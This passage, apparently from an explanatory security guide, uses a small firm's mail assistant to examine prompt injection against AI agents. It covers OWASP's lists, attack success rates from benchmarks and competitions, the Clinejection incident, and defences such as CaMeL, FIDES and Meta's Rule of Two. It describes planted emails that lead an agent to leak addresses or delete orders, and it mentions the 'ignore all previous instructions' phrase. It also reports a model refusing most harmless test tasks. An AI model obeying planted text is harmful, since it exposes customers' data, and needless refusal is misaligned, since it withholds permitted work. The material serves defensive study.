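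For a developer checking the list before launch, the overlap therefore means little more than some repeated reading. It becomes a problem when someone counts incidents to find the most common risk. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) documents this problem in the older list. A deepfake video that spreads political falsehoods could count as misinformation, as the use of AI as a weapon, or as an attack through images and sound. Neither the sorting software nor human reviewers could reliably separate these categories, so whichever one the software chose more often rose in the ranking and the others fell.

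If two companies had identical incidents, one could file most of them under ASI01 and report goal hijacking as its leading problem, while the other could report tool misuse. *The Agent Incident Registry* avoids this by using the codes as a search index, not as a measure of severity or real-world risk.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes a different complaint. It credits both lists with turning scattered research into categories that security teams can test, but says they give too little detail about how attacks appear and are difficult to turn into controls. Cisco was promoting its own, larger framework, though one of its security directors also sat on OWASP's review board. The criticism is fair of the category names, since the bicycle firm's developer can't tell from "Identity and Privilege Abuse" which column rights to revoke. But a list with that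 much detail for every kind of agent would be far too long to serve as a starting point.

### Least agency

OWASP's agentic guidance extends least privilege with "least agency", the principle that an agent should have only the freedom to act that its task requires. Auth0, which sells login software, says OWASP made the change because agents add a new variable, autonomy.

Least privilege limits what an agent's accounts can reach. Least agency also limits how much the model decides and how far it can go before a person or program checks it. Suppose two mail assistants have identical account permissions, including the right to send messages from the support address. One writes a reply to a customer whom ordinary code has already selected. The other reads the whole mailbox every hour, decides whom to contact and keeps going until it judges the work finished. An attacker who planted an email could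 do much more through the second assistant.

The principle can also rule out an agent. Most of the bicycle firm's mail may be from people asking when a parcel will arrive, and a tracking page would answer them without a model choosing anything. The firm would then need the assistant only for messages that require some interpretation.

The older list already covered much of this by naming excessive autonomy as a cause of excessive agency. The new term is still useful because it gives developers a design rule as well as naming a problem. It is harder to audit than least privilege, though, because a database can list every right that `support_agent` holds, but there is no equivalent command for measuring an agent's freedom. A developer can partly assess that freedom by listing the choices left to the model, such as which tool, recipient or record to use and when to stop, and checking whether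 ordinary code could make each one.

### What to do and what to avoid

Sotiropoulos summarises the advice in pairs of dos and don'ts. To prevent attacks, developers should restrict tools tightly, run them in sandboxes, protect memory and accept outside components only in pinned, signed versions. They shouldn't give agents broad privileges or open-ended tools, or let outside text into memory without validating it. To detect attacks, they should log every action and its origin, watch for unexpected tool use, authenticate messages between agents and run regular attack exercises. He advises firms to treat odd behaviour by an agent like a possible insider threat.

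Two other items on his slides are hard to follow literally. Requiring approval for every action would send most of the bicycle firm's mail back to the clerk, and forbidding the assistant to trust instructions from users or other agents would stop it from acting on Ines Duarte's request.

Sotiropoulos also ranks types of agent by risk, which helps a firm decide where to start. He rates an assistant embedded in a supplier's product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, as low risk, with the dangers limited to manipulation and data leaks. He rates a single agent built in-house as medium to high risk and directs its developers to ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03, among others. He rates an agent that uses other companies' MCP tools as high risk and puts supply-chain risks first. The bicycle firm's delete tool came with a ready-made database connector, so the developer has reason to check ASI04 too, even though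 the firm may think of the assistant as its own work.

### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard, which its creators donated to OWASP's GenAI Security Project in 2026, is meant to help apply the guidance while an agent is running, since a list of risks can't itself stop a tool call. OWASP announced the donation on 2 September and says the standard extends its work on identity, controls, governance and testing toward "practical runtime enforcement".

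Runtime enforcement means that software applies a rule while the agent is working, before an action takes effect. At the bicycle firm, the software could intercept the call to `send_email`, compare the recipient with the address in the customer's record and refuse the call if they differ. The firm's developer could write this check without a standard. A shared format would be more useful to a company with agents from several suppliers, which might otherwise have to write the same rule differently for each one.

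The announcement states this purpose but doesn't describe the format of the rules, the points at which software must check them or how a supplier would prove that its product complies. Reports give the standard's version as 0.1, which suggests an early draft. For now, database permissions, mail scopes and a firm's own code around each tool are better-established ways to enforce rules.

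## How often agents obey injected instructions, and how often it happens in practice

Checks around each tool take time to build and make an agent less useful, so a firm will want to know how likely an attack is to succeed. That depends on how often an agent obeys instructions planted in its input, and on how often attackers succeed against agents in everyday use. The two are easy to confuse, but the second also depends on how many people try. If nobody sends the bicycle firm a malicious email, its assistant won't leak an address this way, even if it would obey every planted instruction it read. An assistant that obeys one planted instruction in a thousand may still leak an address if attackers send it thousands of them.

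Researchers have measured the first quantity many times, with widely varying results. There is much less evidence about the second.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Two careful testers can get very different rates from the same agent if one counts each email as an attack and the other counts a whole series of emails as one attack.

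Suppose a tester prepares ten scenarios for the bicycle firm's assistant, such as stealing an address or deleting an order, and sends 20 malicious emails in each. Six of the 200 emails work, spread across three scenarios. The success rate is 3% per attempt but 30% per scenario, because at least one email worked in three of the ten. Researchers often call the per-scenario rate the success rate after k attempts, where k is 20 here. More attempts can raise this rate but not lower it, so it means little unless the tester also states k.

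The kind of attacker matters just as much. A fixed attacker works through a prepared list of texts, which makes it easy to compare models. An adaptive attacker rewrites the text in response to what the agent does. A good score against a fixed attacker can be misleading, because real attackers can adapt and developers may have trained the model on similar texts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested published defences against adaptive attackers, which defeated most of them.

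Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. If the assistant tries to send Ines Duarte's address to a stranger but misspells the stranger's email address, the attack fails only by luck.

### From prepared attacks to stronger ones

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for later tests. In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang, Ying and colleagues built 1,054 test cases from 17 tools that a user might need and 62 that an attacker might want the agent to call. Each case gives the agent a user's request and a tool result containing a planted instruction, which tells the agent either to harm the user directly or to steal private data. An agent running on GPT-4 obeyed the planted instruction in 24% of cases, and the rate nearly doubled when the researchers added a forceful order to ignore all previous instructions. The tool results were prepared text, so the agent never had to operate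 a working mailbox.

*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues, tests agents in a simulated bank, travel agency, chat workspace, and office with email and a calendar. The simulations respond to what the agent does, so the researchers can check whether it actually moved money or sent a message. There are 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. Attacks succeeded in fewer than a quarter of cases against the agents that were best at the ordinary tasks, and adding a separate program to detect attacks brought the rate down to 8%. Some weaker models looked safer, partly because they weren't competent enough to carry out the attacker's task.

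*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, shows how much these results depend on the attacker. The institute tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated systems. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and new attacks written for this model raised that to 81%. Making 25 attempts instead of one increased the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The same text can succeed on a later attempt because a model's output varies from one run to the next.

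### Three public competitions

Competitions attract many people with different ideas, and the participants can adapt. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), Abdelnabi, Fay, Salem and colleagues describe the competition closest to the bicycle firm's situation. Participants attacked a simulated assistant that read a user's email and could send messages. They played an outsider who could only email the user, and had to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. The 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks.

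The organisers checked each attack in stages. The assistant first had to retrieve the email when the user asked an ordinary question, and the defences had to miss it. The model then had to call the sending tool with the right address and text. These separate results give developers more information than a single success rate, because an email that is never retrieved doesn't test whether the model would obey it. The assistant ran on two fairly small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, so the competition is better evidence about methods of attack than about the strongest current models.

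*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger competition, with 22 agents and 44 scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, led an agent to break the rules it had been given. Even so, nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. Text planted in other content worked better than direct attacks by a user. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

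A 2026 competition dealt only with indirect injection. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the agent's answer to the user. This matches the bicycle firm's morning run, where the clerk reads only a summary. Again, about 3% of attempts succeeded (8,648). Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a firm's choice of model can make a large difference to its risk.

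### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which reports its safety tests, gives a much higher rate for the same model. On an indirect-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

The single-attempt rate is about nine times the 0.5% from the competition. The two figures are compatible because the benchmark used attacks that had already proved strong, while the competition counted every attempt, including participants' early failures, and required the attack to stay hidden. Both 0.5% and 63% are real measurements of Claude Opus 4.5, so a writer could make the model look safe or dangerous by choosing which one to cite.

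The success of an attack also depends on the kind of work the agent does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports tests with an adaptive attacker. In programming tasks, the attacker never succeeded, even with 200 attempts per scenario. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The higher success rates may be partly because a screen can show text from many sources in many forms. A mail assistant doesn't closely resemble either case, so its developer can't assume that either set of results applies.

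Anthropic has since released newer models. In Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded, which suggests further improvement, at least for programming. But the test used only 72 scenarios. If attempts within the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the result is closer to zero successes in 72 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Claude Code also has its own software for blocking actions, so the test doesn't measure the models alone.

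### What happens after 200 attempts

Suppose the bicycle firm's assistant obeys 0.5% of malicious emails. If each attempt is independent, the chance that one email fails is 0.995. The chance that 200 emails all fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

```
1 - (1 - 0.005)^200 = 0.63
```

An attacker who sends 200 emails therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending them costs almost nothing. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would reduce that chance to about 18%, but sending 1,000 emails would bring it back to about 63%.

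Real attempts aren't independent, however, because some attacks may be much harder to pull off than others. Suppose half the possible attacks on the assistant never work, and each email in the other half works 1% of the time. The average success rate is still 0.5%. But an attacker who picks one attack at random and tries it 200 times has only about a 43% chance of success, because half the time the chosen attack never works. When attempts tend to succeed or fail together like this, the simple calculation overstates the danger.

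The published tests show the same effect:

| Test | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99% |

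Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one email failed can write a better one, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. The bicycle firm's assistant makes this easier because an attacker can see from its replies how it handled each email. An attacker can also practise in private on a copy of the same model. If the 0.5% came from a test with unskilled or fixed attacks, the calculation could easily understate the danger.

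If an attacker sends one email to each of 200 firms that use the same assistant, and each email has a 0.5% chance of success, the attacker can expect one victim on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the firms' assistants respond alike, there will usually be no victims and occasionally many on the same day.

### Whether a low rate is low enough

Willison argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. His standard comes from flaws like SQL injection, where parameterized queries stop every attack. An attacker chooses which text to send and needs only one success, so the average success rate is a poor guide to whether an attacker will eventually succeed.

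An agent that fails this standard could still be acceptable if a successful attack can do little harm. Firms still employ clerks, who can also fall for fraudulent emails, but they limit what each clerk may do and look for signs of trouble. With the narrow tools described earlier, the firm's assistant might send one customer an incorrect reply, which is tolerable at a rate of 0.5% per malicious email. With the original tools, the firm could lose its customer database at the same rate.

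If the firm watches for failed tool calls, as David C recommends, it may also be able to stop an attack before the 200th email. But if the model doesn't follow a planted instruction, it makes no suspicious call, and the stored email is the only trace of the attempt.

The comparison with the clerk is also weak because a fraud that deceives one clerk may not deceive the next, whereas many firms run the same model. An attacker can put a lot of work into one email and use it against all of them. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across many scenarios and several families of models. An attack may therefore be worth an attacker's time even if its success rate is low enough for one small firm to accept.

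Even a good test result often can't rule out a successful attack. The Trajectory Labs test couldn't exclude a success rate of 0.4% per attempt, and at that rate an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who needs to rule out such an attack has to restrict what the agent can do, because a test of this size isn't enough.

### How OWASP weighed votes against incidents

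None of these tests measures how often attackers succeed against real firms. OWASP tried to use some evidence about that for the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications.

The OWASP LLM Top 10 project collected 7,714 reports from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and found that 6,639 of the reports (86%) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the final ranking and the incident data for 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project's leaders regard the list as a consensus product and didn't want one noisy year of data to override practitioners. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

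The practitioners' vote and the incident data differed most on two entries. Misinformation, which covers false or misleading output, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. Prompt injection came first in the vote and kept first place, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

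A simple weighted average of positions can't produce this result. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incident data, so its average position would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. If Sensitive Information Disclosure was second in both, as its final position suggests, its average would be 2 and it would have ranked first. OWASP may have combined scores instead, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low score in the incident data. ReversingLabs reports that the incident data can move an entry by "a tier", which suggests that entries were grouped into broad bands.

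Judgement may also have influenced the ranking. According to Invicti, prompt injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count. If so, the ranking isn't evidence for that explanation, because OWASP relied on it to produce the ranking.

Summaries of the document differ on where the vote and the data match. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says they agree most clearly on Excessive Agency. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, according to the document, they correspond closely on Sensitive Information Disclosure. In one article, Invicti calls Sensitive Information Disclosure the only entry with full agreement and later says that agreement is clearest on Excessive Agency.

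The claims are compatible if they refer to different risks. The vote and the data may have given Sensitive Information Disclosure the same position, while both supported moving Excessive Agency up. Help Net Security describes the Excessive Agency change in roughly those terms. In either case, the agreement is on relative importance, so the bicycle firm can't use it to estimate how likely it is to lose data this year.

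### What the incident count can and can't show

A low rank doesn't necessarily mean few incidents. If the classifiers put each of the 6,639 reports in a single category, and prompt injection came eleventh, there could be anywhere from a handful of injection reports to about 600. There couldn't be more, because each of the ten categories above it would need at least as many.

Vulnerability databases and harm databases record different things, so adding their entries together doesn't give a count of either attacks or flaws. A vulnerability database records software flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. One includes EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, although there was no evidence of any real victims. A harm database records incidents in which something went wrong.

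Such databases also miss many incidents because they usually record flaws in products that many organisations use. If a stranger's email led the bicycle firm's own assistant to leak an address, the firm might apologise to the customer, change its settings and never report the cause.

The collections that OWASP's project assembles by hand have a similar problem. According to the news site Claw Times, a report by the project covers eight major incidents from the first months of 2026. In one, attackers who breached Mexican government agencies used Claude to automate reconnaissance and write attack code. They were using the model as their own tool, so the incident doesn't help estimate how often outsiders hijack other people's agents.

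To calculate a rate from the number of reported injections, researchers would also need to know how many agents were running and what text they received. No public database records this. If reported injections doubled while the number of agents grew tenfold, the average agent would have become safer.

### Planted text on the open web

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking for attacks directly. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google's security researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text aimed at AI systems. Much of it was fairly harmless, such as jokes played on AI assistants, attempts to keep automated readers away, and attempts to make assistants recommend the writer's business. The researchers also found attempts to steal data or destroy files, but these were mostly unsophisticated. These malicious attempts increased by 32% between November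 2025 and February 2026.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more commercial motives. Its *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes a page for a fraudulent product with hidden instructions for an automated reviewer to approve the advertisement. Other pages tried to obtain payments, leak information or make an agent delete data. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, but this part of its evidence doesn't depend much on trusting the company, because anyone who visits such a page can examine the planted text.

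Both studies show that people are planting instructions in web pages, which is evidence that the threat exists outside laboratories. They don't show how often agents read or obeyed those instructions, and they don't cover private mailboxes. A criminal who wants the bicycle firm's customer data has no reason to put the attack on a public page, because the support address accepts email from anyone.

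At least one injection seems to have caused real damage. The developers of Cline, a programming agent, used another AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an instruction in a report's title could make the sorting agent run an attacker's code, which could then give the attacker the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan wrote that someone else found his test of the method and used it against Cline. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated agent, on users' computers. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times.

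The attacker only had to submit a problem report, much like the customer in the Supabase demonstration. But this attack targeted a real company, and it harmed people who had never used the agent that read the report.

### Why so few injections are on record

OWASP argues that the low count understates the risk because of a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean examples reach a public database. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a French-language summary, goes further and credits large-scale preventive filters with keeping injections out of the public record.

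Defences surely stop some attacks. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, added safeguards cut the success rate of persistent attackers from 78.6% to 57.1%, which still leaves many attacks succeeding. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If that is right, better detection is unlikely to explain most of the low count.

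Defences that limit the damage could instead leave nothing to report, because an agent might obey a planted instruction but have no permission to carry it out. But the same limits should also prevent incidents of Excessive Agency, which rank high in OWASP's data. The defences would therefore have to work much better against prompt injection than against Excessive Agency.

Another weakness of OWASP's explanation is that it fits almost any count of injections. OWASP interprets a low count as a sign that defenders are taking a serious risk seriously, but a high count would also have shown that the risk is serious. Researchers would need other evidence to test the explanation, such as records of blocked attacks or a comparison between firms with strong and weak defences. If defences explain the low count, the weakly defended firms should be suffering many successful injections.

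There may be few capable attackers so far. Someone who wants money can still send a person an ordinary phishing email, which doesn't require knowing which agent the victim uses or what its tools can do. Google's finding that most malicious text on the web was unsophisticated fits this explanation. So do the Supabase and EchoLeak cases, where researchers demonstrated an attack and nobody reported a victim. If this is the main reason, the low count reflects attackers' current habits and could rise quickly as agents gain access to more valuable things.

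How people classify incidents could also hide injections. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese programmer's guide to the new edition, describes an OWASP diagram that arranges the ten risks in rings. Prompt injection is in the outer ring, with the other entry points. Excessive Agency is in the middle ring, among the weaknesses that make an attack worse. The centre contains the effects, which DCOD lists as leaked data, excessive use of resources and misinformation.

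Victims usually notice the effect before the cause. If the bicycle firm's customers complain that strangers have their addresses, the report will describe a data leak, and a classifier may file it under Sensitive Information Disclosure even if an injected email caused it. The Cline incident could easily appear as a supply-chain attack, because users saw a tampered release.

The new ranking gives this explanation only limited support. The incident data pushed up Misinformation, an effect, and would have pushed down Prompt Injection, a way in. But Unbounded Consumption is also an effect, and Help Net Security attributes its rise to the practitioners. Supply Chain fell one place, as did Data and Model Poisoning. Both are ways in, but Excessive Agency moved above them, which is enough to explain the change. A better test would be to check how many of a sample of reported data leaks began with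 planted text.

Finally, many failures have no attacker. Mend.io emphasises cases in which the model was wrong and something downstream relied on its output. Because OWASP's list ranks categories against one another, a large number of these ordinary errors would lower prompt injection's rank even if the number of injections stayed the same. This explains why misinformation ranks so high in the data, but the ranking doesn't show how many injections occur.

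These explanations can all be partly true, and the public data can't show how much each contributes. Direct examples support both the filing problem and the shortage of attackers, but the evidence for the defence effect is mainly what practitioners say about their own work. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that the vote reflects practitioners' worries, whereas the incidents show what has caused harm. A firm deciding what to fix this month might reasonably start with its agent's everyday mistakes. The incident record is less reassuring for a firm about to connect an agent to a public mailbox, because most of the systems in that record may never have faced a determined attacker.

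## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

According to Mend.io, the leads of OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications want developers to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Narrow permissions limit what the bicycle firm's assistant can do, but the model that chooses its actions still reads strangers' emails. Several research groups have designed agents in which the model that chooses actions never sees such emails.

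### Training the model or containing it

Model developers also try to make the model itself harder to fool. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company does this for its browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model could test draft attacks in a simulator and see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI then trained the agent to ignore the attacks that had worked, and used records of them to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

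This approach suits agents whose work nobody can plan in advance. A browser agent, for example, has to read whatever its user opens and decide what to do next based on what it finds. OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". The company compares prompt injection to online scams and aims to make attacks steadily more difficult and expensive.

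Training seems to help. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models with no extra protection. The attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against the newer GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may be due to the benchmark's fixed attacks, since adaptive attackers have beaten every frontier model in larger tests.

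A cautious model can also refuse harmless work. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks that contained no attack. The researchers suspect that the model associated the simulated environment with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in ordinary use.

The dispute is partly about emphasis. In its guidance for companies, OpenAI also says that authorisation and policy controls must work "when agents are mistaken or misaligned", and developers can combine a well-trained model with strict controls. The main disagreement is over whether to contain the model with strict controls and give up some tasks, or to rely on training, keep those tasks and accept that some attacks will succeed.

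### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control is a method from the 1970s for tracking where data comes from and where it may go. The software labels each piece of data, passes the labels on to anything it computes from that data, and checks the labels before taking a sensitive action.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the method to agents. Their labels can record who might have written a piece of data and who may read it. When the software combines two pieces, `x` and `y`, it combines their labels as follows:

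```
writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)
readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

When the software combines two pieces of data, it records everyone who could have written either piece as a possible writer of the result, because any of them may have influenced it. Only people allowed to read both pieces can read the result.

Suppose a stranger emails the bicycle firm and asks it to send Ines Duarte's home address to an outside account. A reply that uses both the email and her record would have these labels:

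| Data | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email | Stranger | Stranger, staff |
| Record 2093 | Ines Duarte, staff | Ines Duarte, staff |
| Reply based on both | Stranger, Ines Duarte, staff | Staff |

Before the software runs `send_email`, it applies two rules. Everyone who will receive the message must be permitted to read its contents, and both the decision to send it and the recipient's address must come from trusted sources. The stranger's request breaks the first rule because the stranger isn't permitted to read the record, and the second because the outside address came from the stranger's email. The software can therefore block the request without recognising the email as an attack.

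The message body can still contain untrusted text. Costa and colleagues allow this because an assistant often has to pass on something it has read. Labels are therefore more flexible than the `reply` tool, which can write to only one address. They would suit an agent that writes to customers, suppliers and couriers but must not mix up their data.

Software can't reliably tell which parts of a model's context window influenced its answer, so it's safest to assume that all of them did. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, the software labels all the assistant's later tool calls as influenced by the stranger and blocks any that must come from a trusted source.

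Costa and colleagues measured the effect in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that many injection tests use. In its Slack workplace, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o completed 93% of tasks without label checks and 20% with them. Labels are practical only if the model that chooses actions avoids reading untrusted text.

### A second model without tools

In April 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$email-summary-1`, which the privileged model can use to have the summary displayed without reading it.

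*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind's researchers found in Willison's pattern. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but text planted in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker.

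### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, fixes this flaw by adding labels to the two-model pattern. Each label records a value's sources and permitted readers. These labels are called capabilities, though Hardy used that word for a reference that grants access to something.

Suppose the clerk asks the bicycle firm's assistant, "Send Ines Duarte her delivery date. Her new email address is in her latest message." CaMeL would handle the request like this:

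1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python:

```
message = read_latest_message("Ines Duarte")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the new email address", message, EmailAddress)
order = find_latest_order("Ines Duarte")
send_email(to=address, body=order.delivery_date)
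```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the message and labels it as text from outside the firm.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns an email address. The interpreter stores the address in a variable, and the planning model doesn't see it.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted because it came from the message.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool call and the labels of its arguments. The policy finds that the recipient is untrusted, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the clerk to approve it.

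If the message also contains an instruction to delete every order, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no line that deletes orders. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection reaching the quarantined model can change only the value in a variable. If that value is an attacker's address, the policy stops it in step 5.

The policy also blocks the email if the address really is Ines Duarte's new one, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct.

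### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while maintaining "comparable task performance". Other researchers who have since run CaMeL found a much larger loss in task performance.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 37.5% of the runs on both models they tried with its policies on, and 67% on one model and 71% on the other with the policies off. Even with the policies off, CaMeL kept untrusted text away from the planning model, so the higher figures aren't for an unprotected agent.

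*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 but did slightly worse against attacks. Both studies promote a rival design, so their authors had little reason to optimize CaMeL. Still, in both, CaMeL blocked the attacks but left most of the ordinary tasks unfinished.

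Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks with its policies switched off, so their results show only the loss from separating the plan from the data. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

One reason for the loss is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's result before it has seen one. An ordinary agent can look at what `find_customer` returns and find the address. CaMeL's planner needs a description of the format beforehand, so the researchers had to add these descriptions to the benchmarks' tools. A developer would have to do the same, but only once for each tool.

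Failed plans also waste time and money. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. In their example, a security agent investigates an alert at length and then can't isolate the affected machine, because the plan never included the approval that step requires. CaMeLoT, their extension, checks the possible paths through the program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows it to the planning model, which can then write a better plan. It can also enforce rules about the whole run, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

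CaMeL can also save money, because reading an email is easier than planning and a smaller model can do it. Willison notes that this model could run on the user's own computer, so the company that supplies the planning model would not see the emails.

### FIDES and the six design patterns

FIDES, Microsoft's system from Costa and colleagues' paper, hides less from the planning model. It replaces a tool result with a variable name only if the result is less trusted than what the model has already read. The model can then choose one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing the whole program at the start.

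The researchers compared FIDES with an ordinary agent in AgentDojo's four workplaces. Both ran on GPT-4o, and the figures are the percentages of tasks they completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

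The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without label checks, and none against either agent with them. In three workplaces, FIDES recovered part of the work lost to the checks. It did worse in travel, where the rules let many tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text. The ordinary agent could therefore keep working as usual there, while FIDES failed some tasks because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

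CaMeL and FIDES are both versions of a more general approach. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, introduces a paper of the same name by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. Their patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". There are six, and each forbids something different:

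| Pattern | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Action selector | Showing the model the results of the actions it picks from a fixed list |
| Plan, then execute | Adding or changing actions after reading untrusted text |
| Map-reduce | Letting one document influence how the agent processes another |
| Dual model | Showing untrusted text to the model that can call tools |
| Code, then execute | Acting outside a program that the model wrote beforehand |
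| Context minimisation | Keeping text in the context window once the agent no longer needs it |

The bicycle firm's narrow design already uses part of the map-reduce pattern, because it starts a fresh context window for each message. An action selector could handle many of the remaining emails. The model would choose from a few prepared replies, such as a link to the tracking page, and a stranger could at worst make it choose the wrong one.

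### Meta's Rule of Two

A twelve-person firm is unlikely to build its own interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that its developer could apply in an afternoon. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
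- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to check them. A new session starts with a fresh context window.

Willison's three conditions for data theft partly inspired the rule, but Meta's version also covers sabotage. The imaginary second agent, which deleted orders based on customers' cancellation notes, didn't meet all three of Willison's conditions. Under Meta's rule, it would need supervision because it processes outsiders' text, changes records, and has access to the order database, which is arguably a sensitive system.

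The firm's original support assistant has all three properties. Meta suggests ways to remove each one from a similar example, Email-Bot. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders, but a support address has to accept mail from anyone. It could work without private data, but then the firm's assistant couldn't look up an order. The remaining option is to let the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or to have a person check each draft.

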